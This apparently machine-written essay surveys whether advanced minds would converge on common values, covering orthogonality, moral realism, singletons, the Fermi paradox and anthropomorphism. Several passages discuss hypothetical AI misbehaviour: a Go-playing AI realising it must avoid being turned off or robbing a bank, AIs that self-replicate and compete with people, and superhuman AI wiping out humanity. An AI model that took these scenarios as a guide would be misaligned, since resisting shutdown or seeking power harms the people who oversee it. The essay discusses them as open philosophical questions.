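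Bostrom lists some reasons an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt keeping its word as a final goal so that others can trust it, or drop a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and rarely matters. Such changes could bring some minds closer together, but they depend on who has power over whom and what each side wants, so they give no reason to expect every mind to end up with the same goal.

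### The case for a single resting point

For advanced minds to have the same ends, something would have to draw them all towards one goal regardless of where they started. The most developed proposal is that moral truth would do this. Häggström breaks the argument into three premises.

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone happens to want.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
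3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute every part of it. Someone who gave each premise an even chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all three together one chance in eight.

The first premise, moral realism, fits the way people talk about serious wrongs. Torturing a child for fun seems wrong even if everyone approves. But certainty about a moral judgement doesn't settle what makes it true. The philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks moral statements express attitudes, says he is just as sure as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong.

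The second premise requires that a mind have some way to find moral truths. An agent has to learn what its actions lead to, or it will fail to achieve its goals. But if its goal is to make cubes, a mistake about justice may never cause it to fail. A superintelligence would presumably be better than people at spotting contradictions and hidden assumptions in moral arguments, which might be enough to find moral truths if they follow from reasoning alone. If they do not, it is hard to say what evidence would reveal them.

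Even a mind that had discovered the truth might not care about it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume is the best-known opponent of the third premise. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) quotes his claim that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions." For Hume's followers, a belief is supposed to fit the world, so a mind should change it if the world turns out to be different, whereas a desire moves the mind to change the world. New information can still redirect a desire. Someone who wants a glass of gin will put it down on learning that it contains petrol, but only because they never wanted to drink petrol. On this view, the cube-maker could learn that its work is wrong and carry on, just as a person can learn that an activity breaks the rules of a religion they do not follow and keep doing it.

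Followers of Immanuel Kant reply that any mind that acts for reasons is already committed to morality, whatever else it wants. A person who makes a false promise to get a loan relies on others to keep their promises, and so could not consistently want everyone to make false ones. On this view, anyone who treats something as a reason for themselves must accept that it would be a reason for anyone in the same position. An agent that ignored this would be making a mistake in reasoning, and we would expect a superintelligence to make fewer such mistakes.

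The Kantian argument is strongest against agents that make exceptions for themselves. The cube-maker may not be one, since it could accept, and even welcome, a rule that every agent should make titanium cubes. Kant also required people to treat other rational beings as more than means, which would rule out turning them into cubes, but his critics deny that this follows from consistency alone. And a principle that rules out certain ways of acting may still leave a choice of goals. Two agents could both be honest and respectful while one devoted itself to music and the other to astronomy. In that case, Kantian reasoning would narrow the range of goals that agents could settle on, but not to a single one.

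Bostrom has a further reply, which works even if Kant was right about rational agents. A system could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty responds to moral reasons. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future like anyone else, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on a Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. If superintelligence requires only that sort of skill, the third premise fails for some superintelligent minds.

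### Understanding suffering

In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), the philosopher David Pearce argues that a full superintelligence must master the subjective side of the world as well as the formal side. He considers agony as much a part of nature as gravity, so a mind that doesn't know what agony is like is ignorant of something basic. He also thinks that a mind that does know what it is like must know that it matters: "Agony that doesn't inherently matter isn't agony." If he is right, a mind that fully understood suffering could not be indifferent to it.

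This version of the third premise is more concrete because it identifies the knowledge that is supposed to move whoever has it. It is plausible for one's own pain, since someone in agony does not need a further desire to see a reason to stop it. It is harder to extend to other people's pain. A torturer can understand very well how much a victim suffers and use that understanding to make the suffering worse. Pearce could reply that the torturer's understanding is incomplete, since the torturer does not feel the victim's pain as he would feel his own. But if complete understanding means acquiring the feeling together with its power to motivate, the cube-maker has a reason to avoid it, because, like accepting the offer of happiness, it would lead to fewer cubes. The cube-maker could still learn enough about pain to predict what people in pain will do.

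Pearce also believes that digital computers cannot be conscious. His argument therefore implies that an advanced computer program would never be a superintelligence in his sense, however good it was at achieving its goals, and gives no reason to expect that the program would come to care about suffering.

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reach a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. In a 2021 paper that Häggström discusses, they argue that the usual case for AI risk uses two different ideas of intelligence. In the orthogonality thesis, intelligence means skill in pursuing a given goal. Superintelligence, however, is supposed to be general, and a general intelligence can also think about ethics and ask whether its goal is worth pursuing.

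Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent AI that wants to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose that it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. They say it seems arbitrary to assume that an AI that can work out everything else relevant would not also reason about its own goals.

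Häggström agrees that the AI could consider the idea that killing everyone is bad, but not that it would have to accept it. Greater intelligence makes some beliefs less likely, such as the belief that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the AI would reach this conclusion about killing everyone depends on whether it is true and on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false when killing everyone leaves the number of wins unchanged. If it means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the AI can agree that the claim is true and still not care. For the conclusion to change what the AI does, "bad" has to refer to something that would motivate any intelligent agent, and the argument then depends again on all three premises about moral truth.

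Müller and Cannon are right that a general intelligence could question its goals, but it needs a standard by which to reject one. People usually find that standard among their other values. Someone who gives up a career to look after a parent, for example, already cared about both. A mind with many values could revise itself extensively in this way, but the result would depend on the values it began with.

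If advanced minds would all converge on the same values, people might not welcome those values. If only pleasure has value, the best use of matter may be the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which nearly all of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure and people would keep the Milky Way. An essay published by Oxford University Press considers a stranger possibility. Every rational agent wants knowledge, and a superintelligence that came to understand the universe might discover a God or cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant. Even an AI designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set humans aside.

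### Whether intelligence comes with values

All these arguments treat intelligence and values as separate and ask whether one affects the other. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that they can be separated. He starts from the problem of deciding what to think about. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, a chess game has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, too many for any computer to examine. The real world offers far more possibilities than chess. A mind therefore has to concentrate on the few that are relevant, and which ones are relevant depends on what matters to it.

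Living things acquired this ability through evolution. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is using taste to avoid a mistake that might kill it. Evolution added many more such filters, including fear, curiosity and attachment, which often conflict and limit one another. Heylighen thinks that language models solve the problem by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step.

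Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence. He argues that an agent that tried to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider rust, termites, earthquakes, software bugs and endless other problems. Its solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites makes rust more likely. He concludes that a mind devoted to one overriding goal would be overwhelmed by the possibilities long before it became dangerous.

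The chess engine Stockfish, however, beats every human player in pursuit of a single goal, even though it cannot examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either. It too has a filter, an estimate of which positions are likely to lead to a win. Heylighen's argument shows that a mind needs some sense of what is relevant to its goals, but not that those goals must be human or numerous. An agent can also remove the largest obstacle without removing all of them.

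Heylighen's argument is more persuasive about how actual minds acquire their values. If a system learns what to want and what to notice from the same material, its goals will not be a random draw from all possible goals. Language models would start with goals similar to people's, including a mixture of values that no single score can capture. Heylighen regards such a mixture as a strength that a superintelligence would keep, so he does not expect minds to settle on one supreme goal. But an AI that had not learned from people could start with different goals.

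Heylighen's view is generally reassuring, but he makes an exception for AI agents that could copy themselves with variations. The versions that spread best would become the most common, whether or not they were useful to anyone. They might then evolve an interest in their own growth and compete with people for electricity. Natural selection could therefore give a whole population similar goals, even if no individual mind reconsidered its own.

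## Whether many minds would become one, and what a silent sky shows

Competition might also make civilisations alike by eliminating all kinds but one, or separate minds might merge. Some writers predict that every advanced civilisation meets the same fate, and use this to explain why nobody has found signs of aliens.

### One decision-maker, many civilisations

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes a singleton as the only decision-maker at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and who gets which land. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks life from Earth will probably form one eventually, partly because human societies have already grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into nation states and international bodies.

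A singleton could contain many people with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. There could also be many singletons in the universe, if they were too far apart to affect one another. If a thousand planets each came under a single government, one might preserve its forests while another covered its land with computers.

Yampolskiy inferred a singleton from a shared design. Bostrom mentions that one could also arise from shared values, since all advanced cultures would together count as one agency if they came to want the same things. This is not a reason to expect their values to converge.

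Singletons might even help civilisations stay different. Where many independent powers compete, each has to keep up with its rivals or lose ground. A singleton has no rivals, so it could devote half its resources to music for a million years without being overtaken.

### What competition favours

If there is no singleton, Bostrom expects a race to colonise space, as in a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Such a race would favour civilisations that expand. Suppose 1,000 civilisations start with one star each, and 999 of them stay at home. The remaining one doubles its number of stars every 100,000 years. After a million years it has 1,024 stars, slightly more than the rest combined. After two million years it has over a million, or 99.9 per cent of the total.

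The calculation is the same whatever the expanding civilisation wants. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that a civilisation with little interest in the distant future might never attempt a project that takes so long. Those active on the largest scales would then be mostly patient. Competition could also favour cooperation, depending on how much the competitors gain by working together.

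Selection of this kind determines who occupies most of the space, but it doesn't make independent civilisations alike. In the example, 999 out of 1,000 stayed at home. The winner's million stars would resemble one another because one civilisation settled them all, so they would count as a single case of expansion.

Distance makes it hard for the winner to remain a single mind. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so outposts would have to deal with emergencies on their own. Even an AI that wants only paperclips has a reason to fill its territory with intelligent systems as well as paperclips, because paperclips can't respond to unexpected dangers. These systems would work better if they adapted to local conditions, and an AI with specialised outposts might defeat a rival whose outposts were all the same. Competition between agents with very different goals could therefore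 fill space with many different intelligences, whichever agent won.

This is a better argument for a variety of skills than for a variety of values. The AI would want every outpost to keep serving its goal, however much their methods differed. It would also devote only as many resources to intelligence as the dangers justified. But it would have to keep the outposts' goals from drifting over millions of years, with no quick way to correct them, and any outposts whose goals did drift would become its rivals.

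### Whether artificial minds would merge

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, expects the opposite of this scattering, with artificial minds joining together wherever they meet. His study uses the Drake equation, a standard way to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

N = R · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The next three terms are the fractions of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then detectable technology. L is how many years such a civilisation lasts.

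Most of these values are very uncertain, so De Visscher drew them at random from wide ranges, at least 100,000 times. He calculated one number for biological civilisations and another for artificial intelligences. AI dominated the Milky Way in 48 per cent of the runs and biological intelligence did in 16 per cent. The other 36 per cent had neither. AI dominated the observable universe in 99.5 per cent of runs.

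De Visscher assumed that AIs would spread much faster than biological civilisations, so he counted a galaxy as AI-dominated whenever the expected number of AIs was above one, however many biological civilisations it also had. In one variant, biological civilisations were about 100 times as numerous as AIs, but the galaxy still counted as AI-dominated in 48 per cent of runs and as dominated by biology in only 29 per cent.

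The simulation does not include mergers. De Visscher assumes that two AIs that met would try to absorb each other's intelligence, because this would have far greater advantages than any other strategy. He concludes that the merged network would contain no "rogue entities". He also concludes that people have not noticed it because it is not interested in them and wastes no energy on signals they could detect.

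Two AIs with different goals might well gain from merging. Suppose each controls 100 stars. A war would destroy 40 of the 200 and give each side an even chance of taking the rest, so each could expect 80. If they agreed on a border and each used the output of 10 stars for defence, each would have 90 left. A merged mind could do without that defence and devote 100 stars to each goal.

But each AI would have to trust the merged mind to keep the bargain, and some goals are too opposed for any bargain. Sandberg and colleagues think that two mature civilisations might fight, keep a border between them, or, if their goals were compatible, join. Their example of incompatible goals is a civilisation that wants to minimise suffering meeting one that plans to maintain a great deal of it. The goals of a merged mind would also depend on who had joined it, so mergers in different galaxies could produce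 very different minds.

### Turning inward

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations turn to "inner space". In his account, they build ever smaller, denser and more efficient computers until they reach something like a black hole, where they may merge with other civilisations that have done the same, without first having to meet in ordinary space. The general idea that advanced civilisations become unrecognisable is much older. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) traces it to the Russian space theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky.

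Smart bases his prediction on an analogy with biology. Evolution is largely unpredictable, but an embryo develops in much the same way each time, and genetically identical twins end up very similar. He thinks the universe also has both kinds of process, and that the turn to inner space is part of its development. Civilisations that did not make this turn would be developmental failures, and very rare.

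An embryo develops predictably because it inherits genes that natural selection has shaped over many generations. A universe could also develop predictably if it had descended from other universes and inherited something from them. Smart points out that several cosmologists have proposed that universes reproduce, but this remains speculation. He also believes that machine life is inevitable and that advanced networks become more ethical, but he concedes in an essay on the website Centauri Dreams that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs".

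Dense computers are faster, but a civilisation could build them at home and still send probes to other stars. Ivliev (2026) calculates in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. A large power station produces that much in about half a day.

Smart's hypothesis makes predictions that astronomers could test. Each civilisation should stop leaking radio signals as it matures, and planets with signs of life should be scarcer in the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where civilisations have had longer to disappear.

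### Waiting for the cold

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggest instead that old civilisations are asleep. Some animals aestivate, which means that they sleep through a hot summer, and a civilisation might do the same until the universe is colder. The argument starts from a physical limit on computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb it. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature of space will approach a minimum of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same energy would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore claim its resources early, leave machines to guard them and wait.

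The factor of 10³⁰ follows from the formula and the two temperatures. Sandberg and colleagues assume the rest of the hypothesis, though they give reasons for it. Some civilisations must have matured long before ours, expanded over large regions, solved their internal disputes and kept control of their territory. At least some must choose to sleep, and they must be nearly invisible while asleep. They must also value computation, or something that depends on it.

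In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reject the argument for waiting. Under the formula, waiting is worthwhile only if the waste heat has to go into the background radiation. But the universe is now full of objects at different temperatures, and an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and put the waste heat into the cold one. This can continue until the two reach the same temperature, and nothing is lost by doing it now rather than later.

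According to Bennett and colleagues, a civilisation would have no reason to wait while it still had reachable matter to take control of or such differences to use up. Until then, the cooling of space would give it another reason to seize more matter. The same desire for computation could therefore make a civilisation active instead of dormant.

Predictions about what rational AI would do conflict in the same way. Ivliev discusses a proposal by the astrophysicist Sergey Popov that civilisations guided by rational AI would not expand across the galaxy if the main motives were prestige or romance. Ivliev argues that rational AI would favour at least some quiet expansion, because it would protect life and knowledge from disaster using few resources. What such civilisations would do depends on their goals and the risks they face, as well as on their rationality.

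### If they all behaved alike

In 1950, during a conversation at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. The puzzle behind his question, which Conway Morris also raised, is now called the Fermi paradox. The galaxy has more than 100 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old, yet we have found no sign of another civilisation. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that a single spacefaring species could have reached every part of the galaxy by now. Probes travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross it in about 10 million years.

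If all advanced minds were alike, they might all be silent for the same reason. Possible reasons include transcension, aestivation and the zoo hypothesis, in which aliens deliberately leave Earth alone. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, call this kind of reasoning the "monocultural fallacy". It assumes that every alien species behaves the same way, when a single exception could break the silence.

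If each of n civilisations has an independent probability p of deviating, the probability that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 civilisations and a 1 per cent chance for each, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent.

| Number of civilisations | No exceptions if each has a 1% chance of deviating | No exceptions if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
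| 10,000 | Effectively zero | 0.005% |

The number of civilisations could be much larger. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, considers an optimistic version of the Drake equation in which one technological species appears in the galaxy every year, so about 10 billion would have existed by now. If only one in a billion had settled the galaxy or left some other unmistakable trace, we would expect ten exceptions.

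The formula assumes that civilisations act independently, but they might not. Sandberg and colleagues accept that one unusual civilisation, or a group within it, could undermine an explanation based on shared behaviour. They suggest that an old civilisation might enforce silence throughout its territory, and that Earth might lie within that territory. In that case the silence would show how powerful one civilisation was, and the others might obey while wanting quite different things.

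Such a rule would be hard to establish across the galaxy. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, simulated civilisations that appeared at random times and places. A civilisation joined an older one's group only if a signal from the older one could have reached it, and so influenced it, before it developed advanced technology. Most simulations produced several groups. A single group required many civilisations that typically lasted several million years and appeared no more than a few million years apart. Separate groups could still agree on a common policy later, or one could impose its policy on the rest, but Forgan did not model their politics.

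The galaxy could also be quiet because civilisations face the same limits, even if their minds differ. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) considers the possibility that technology never becomes much more powerful than people can already imagine. If interstellar travel is too difficult for anyone, civilisations with completely different goals will all stay in their own star systems.

People have not been listening for long, either. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) modelled planets on which life arises, advances and dies out at random. They estimated the chance that a signal from one of these planets would have reached Earth during the roughly 65 years in which people could have detected it. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median estimate was under 42 per cent, and it was under 6 per cent if life usually takes as long as it did on Earth to reach the space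 age. These results help explain the lack of radio signals, but the model leaves out interstellar settlement, so they do not answer Hart's argument.

### If nobody is there

The sky may also be silent because there is nobody to hear. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from treating guesses as known values. They illustrate this with nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, whose product is the chance that a civilisation arises at a particular star. If each factor is set to its average of 0.1, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

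But several of the factors could be much smaller than 0.1, which would make their product tiny. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew all nine at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of cases. The average number of civilisations was still 100, but a few crowded galaxies accounted for much of it.

They then used ranges based on current scientific knowledge. The origin of life was by far the most uncertain factor, because nobody knows how easily chemistry produces something that can evolve. Before taking the silence into account, they put the probability that humanity is alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Afterwards, the probability was 53 to 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and 39 to 85 per cent for the observable universe, depending on which evidence they used. The lack of any settlement raised the estimates far more than the lack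 of signals from nearby stars, which made little difference.

The result depends heavily on how rare De Visscher allows life to be. On his main assumptions, the chance that the observable universe contains no other intelligence was 0.13 per cent. When he allowed life to be much rarer, that chance rose to about 70 per cent. He left the rarest cases out of his main assumptions because they would imply a universe far larger than the part people can observe, which nobody could test. An untestable possibility can still be true, so his reason for excluding these cases is practical and does not show that life is common.

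If nobody else exists, we cannot learn from the silence whether advanced minds converge, because there are no other minds to compare. Silence alone also cannot favour a galaxy of quiet civilisations over an empty one, since both predict it equally well. Suppose you start with 50 per cent credence that the galaxy is otherwise empty, 5 per cent that it is full of civilisations that some law keeps quiet, and 45 per cent that it holds 1,000 civilisations that each have an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing themselves. Complete silence would almost rule out the third possibility. Your credence would rise to 91 per cent in an empty galaxy and 9 per cent in the law, but the odds between them would still be ten to one.

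To change those odds, we would need evidence that civilisations had existed and stayed quiet. Crawford suggests searching the soil of the Moon and planets for microscopic fragments of artificial material. Any species that worked in space on a large scale would produce debris, and starlight would push the smallest pieces into interstellar space, where even a civilisation trying to hide might be unable to recover them. If the fragments came from many sources, we would need to explain why so many civilisations had gone unnoticed, and one possible explanation would be that they behaved alike.

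## The argument against anthropomorphising

Since nobody has met an alien civilisation, people have had to imagine one from the minds they know, and the results tend to resemble the people imagining them. In *Imagining the Alien*, Djorgovski (2025) points out that worshippers usually gave their gods the clothes and technology of their own time. In 1835 the New York newspaper *The Sun* printed an invented report of life on the Moon, including humans with fur and bat wings. When radio was new, Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all thought they had picked up signals from Mars. Marconi believed the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. The three men were working at frequencies of a few kilohertz, which cannot get through the Earth's upper atmosphere.

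Mid-twentieth-century pulp magazine covers often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a beautiful woman. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the illustrators never asked why a giant insect would want her, but put themselves in its place, found her attractive, and didn't notice that the attraction was their own. No cover showed a man carrying off a giant bug. Djorgovski suggests another explanation, that the publishers were selling to teenage boys.

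### Why people see themselves in other minds

Yudkowsky argues in *Humans in Funny Suits*, on Read the Sequences, that people predict each other by using their own brains as a model, because nobody can work out what each of another person's neurons will do. To guess what an angry colleague will do, you imagine being angry about the same thing and see what you feel like doing. He calls this "empathic inference". It works because human brains are very similar, and for most of history other humans were the only minds anyone needed to predict in detail.

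Predicting what another mind will do by imagining yourself in its place requires no understanding of how brains work. In the same way, you can find out what a button on someone's phone does by pressing it on your own, if both are the same model. If the models differ, you will still get an answer, but it may be wrong, with no sign of the error. Yudkowsky adds that we may be unable to imagine some minds this way at all. We can describe a creature that sees in four spatial dimensions, but we can't make our own visual system work that way. Similarly, we could describe an emotion that no human has ever felt, but we couldn't make ourselves feel it.

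*Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on the subject, explains that people also draw on what they know about humans in general. Someone who has never had stage fright can still predict that a nervous speaker will talk too fast. But this knowledge comes from humans too, so it is no more reliable than personal experience for predicting how an alien would behave.

We don't see a mind in everything, however. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three factors that affect how likely people are to anthropomorphise:

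- **Elicited agent knowledge:** how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind, and how well it seems to fit. With robots, according to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a human shape, a voice or gestures can trigger it.
- **Effectance motivation:** the wish to understand and predict the things one has to deal with.
- **Sociality motivation:** the wish for company.

A lonely person should therefore be especially likely to treat an unreliable robot with a face as a person. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested the second factor in five studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. People anthropomorphised something more when the researchers increased their motivation to predict and control it, for example by making it seem less predictable. Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me* describes research in which thinking about such objects activated the same parts of the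 brain as thinking about other people's mental states.

A superintelligence would be hard to predict, and people would badly want to predict it. If it also talked, all the conditions that lead people to see a human mind in something would be present, whether or not it had one. This is a reason to distrust the impression, but it doesn't show that the impression is false, since people would also see human emotions in a being that had them. To show that the inference is unsound, we need an argument about minds themselves.

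### The argument in three steps

1. Human traits such as kindness, boredom and resentment come from particular machinery in the brain, which evolved to deal with problems that human ancestors faced.
2. A different mind could do the same cognitive work with different machinery.
3. A mind's intelligence is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that it has any particular human trait.

People in every known culture appear to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, but this is weak evidence that any mind would, and so a weak objection to the first step. Yudkowsky points out that members of a sexually reproducing species have to be alike in their complex parts, because each child combines genes from two parents and the parts have to fit together. All humans inherited their emotions from the same ancestors, so they count as roughly one case when judging what minds in general are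 like.

The second step needs the most support. Yudkowsky's example is natural selection, which produced eyes and wings without feeling anything. Natural selection is not a mind, so this shows only that some design work can happen without emotion. Shanahan expects that features of human consciousness could occur separately in AI. A machine might, for instance, be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and be unable to suffer.

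The step could still fail for a particular trait if the only practical way to do some essential mental task involved that trait, because any capable mind would then have it. Curiosity is perhaps the most serious candidate. Even if the argument holds, a given mind might have the trait, but we would need more evidence than its intelligence to conclude that it does.

### Deep Blue's pawn

In chess, people could check what was going on inside the machine. In 1989 an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, the world champion, whether a computer would ever hold his title. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said, "A machine will always remain a machine." He thought a machine would need intuition and imagination to surpass human intelligence, and he asked whether the interviewer could picture one writing a novel or conducting their interview.

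In February 1996 Kasparov played a match against Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM. In the first game, which Kasparov lost, Deep Blue moved a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. The sacrifice broke up his line of pawns and opened the board around his king. Kasparov could see no forced way for Deep Blue to win the pawn back, but he thought he might have played the same move himself, on instinct. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move".

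Deep Blue found such moves by searching through possible moves and replies and scoring the positions they led to. Suppose a sacrifice loses one pawn immediately but wins two pawns five moves later, even against the best defence. A program that looks two moves ahead will score the sacrifice at −1 and reject it, while one that looks six moves ahead will score it at +1 and play it. Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated as far as the recovery of its pawn, so it had not scored the move as a sacrifice.

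Deep Blue did not enjoy chess or want to prove itself. We can be sure of this because its engineers wrote the program and knew what each part did. A young player who lost all interest in chess would soon stop improving, but Deep Blue's play never depended on interest. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting it to play badly for lack of interest with expecting a robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

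Intuition is a less clear case than passion. Deep Blue's engineers had given it rules for scoring features such as pawn structure and king safety, so it contained some human judgement in another form. Today's best programs, including Stockfish, combine search with a neural network that evaluates a position without searching ahead, and they play worse without either one. Kasparov was therefore right that something like intuition is useful in chess, but wrong to think that a machine without it would never find an inspired move.

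Kasparov went on to win the 1996 match by three games to one, with two draws, and lost a rematch the following year. A machine's success at chess, which has fixed rules and a clear goal, can't show that every kind of thinking is possible without human feelings. Language models can now write fiction and conduct interviews, but they learned from human writing, so Deep Blue is a better test of whether a mind can do the same work as humans without thinking like them.

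### Resentful machines and runaway lawnmowers

The argument applies to unpleasant traits as much as to pleasant ones. Some people worry that future AIs will resent having worked without pay and will take revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, but they reject this reason for expecting it. Resentment in humans depends on brain circuits that make people care about fairness. An AI could know that nobody had paid it and not mind. Hatred also needs its own explanation. An AI might destroy a town to build on the land while feeling no more hostility towards the residents than a builder feels towards ants.

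Lust for power is easy to confuse with instrumental reasons for seeking it. High rank brought many of our ancestors food, allies and mates, which may be why some people enjoy power for its own sake. An AI might seek power only because it was useful, and could therefore behave differently from those people. An AI that wanted only a complete catalogue of the world's beetles would hand its money and computers to anyone who could finish the catalogue sooner, whereas a person who loved ruling might cling to office after it had stopped serving any other purpose.

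The opposite error, mechanomorphism, is to assume that an artificial mind must behave like a stereotypical machine. One example is the prediction that an AI will carry on with its task, like a runaway lawnmower, and destroy humanity without realising that people wanted something else. An AI good at predicting the world would also be good at predicting people, so it would know what they had meant. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it would understand what people wanted but not care about it.

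Kasparov's remarks in 1989 show how close the two errors can be. He seems to have imagined a chess computer as a human player without the creative parts, able to make the logical moves but not the surprising ones. This assumes that the human way of playing is the only way. The film *The Matrix* combines the errors more openly. Its machines are supposed to be coldly rational, but they are disgusted by human emotion, and disgust is itself an emotion.

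Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people divide the world too sharply into animals and objects. Some patients with brain damage can recognise objects by sight but not animals, while others have the reverse problem. This is good evidence that the brain handles the two categories separately, but the claim that the same division misleads people about AI is only a guess.

### Two to the power of a trillion

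Yudkowsky makes a broader argument against generalising about minds, based on how many are possible. On Read the Sequences, he considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, and puts their number at 2 to the power of a trillion. Any claim about all these minds has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one of them has a certain property has that many chances to be true. He therefore warns against saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

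Nearly all strings of a trillion bits would not describe anything that works, but this hardly affects the argument. If only one string in 2 to the power of half a trillion described a mind, there would still be 2 to the power of half a trillion possible minds.

A more important limit is that the number of chances for an exception doesn't matter if a proof rules exceptions out. Infinitely many even numbers are greater than 2, but none is prime, because 2 divides them all. Similarly, the theorem by Richens and colleagues about world models holds for every agent that meets its conditions, however many there are. The counting argument is a good answer to someone who says that all minds must love music because they cannot imagine one that doesn't, but not to someone who can show why a mind would need the trait.

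The main objection is that a count is not a probability. To find the chance that a future mind will have some trait, we have to weight every possible mind by how likely it is to be the one that arises:

P(trait) = Σ_m P(m) · t(m)

Here P(m) is the probability that mind m arises, and t(m) is 1 if it has the trait and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible designs have a sense of humour. If all the designs are equally likely, the chance of humour is 1 per cent. If the process that makes minds can produce only 20 of them, all equally likely and including the 10 with a sense of humour, the chance is 50 per cent. Similarly, almost none of the roughly 3 × 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of 100 letters are English, but nearly all the text in an English library is.

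Evolution and training both reach only a small part of the space of possible minds. Natural selection keeps whatever helps animals reproduce, and developers keep the systems that do well in training and testing. Readers of Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) debated how well one can predict the results. Falk Lieder thought people's love of ice cream was predictable, because animals need some way to detect food that is good for them, and a simple detector will also respond to a new food with the same features. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries from natural selection alone.

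The starting point matters too. Breeders made dogs friendly by selecting against aggression, but nobody has managed to domesticate zebras, as a commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out.

The objection shows that we can't infer probabilities from the number of possible minds, but it doesn't show that human traits are likely. A process could reliably produce minds that closely resemble one another but are very unlike ours. We therefore have to ask what kinds of minds a particular process tends to produce. Yudkowsky reaches much the same conclusion when he advises predicting what a mind will do from its particular makeup rather than from the fact that it is a mind.

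### Shanahan's map

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), the cognitive scientist Murray Shanahan maps the space of possible minds by how human-like each one is and how much capacity for consciousness it has. A brick is at the bottom of both scales. The corner for minds that are highly conscious but very unlike humans is empty, and Shanahan calls it the "void of inscrutability".

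Shanahan rejects the idea that the corner could be full of minds whose experiences we will never know about. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from how people use them about beings with whom they share a world. Before we can sensibly ask whether a stranger kind of being is conscious, we must be able to encounter it, at least in principle.

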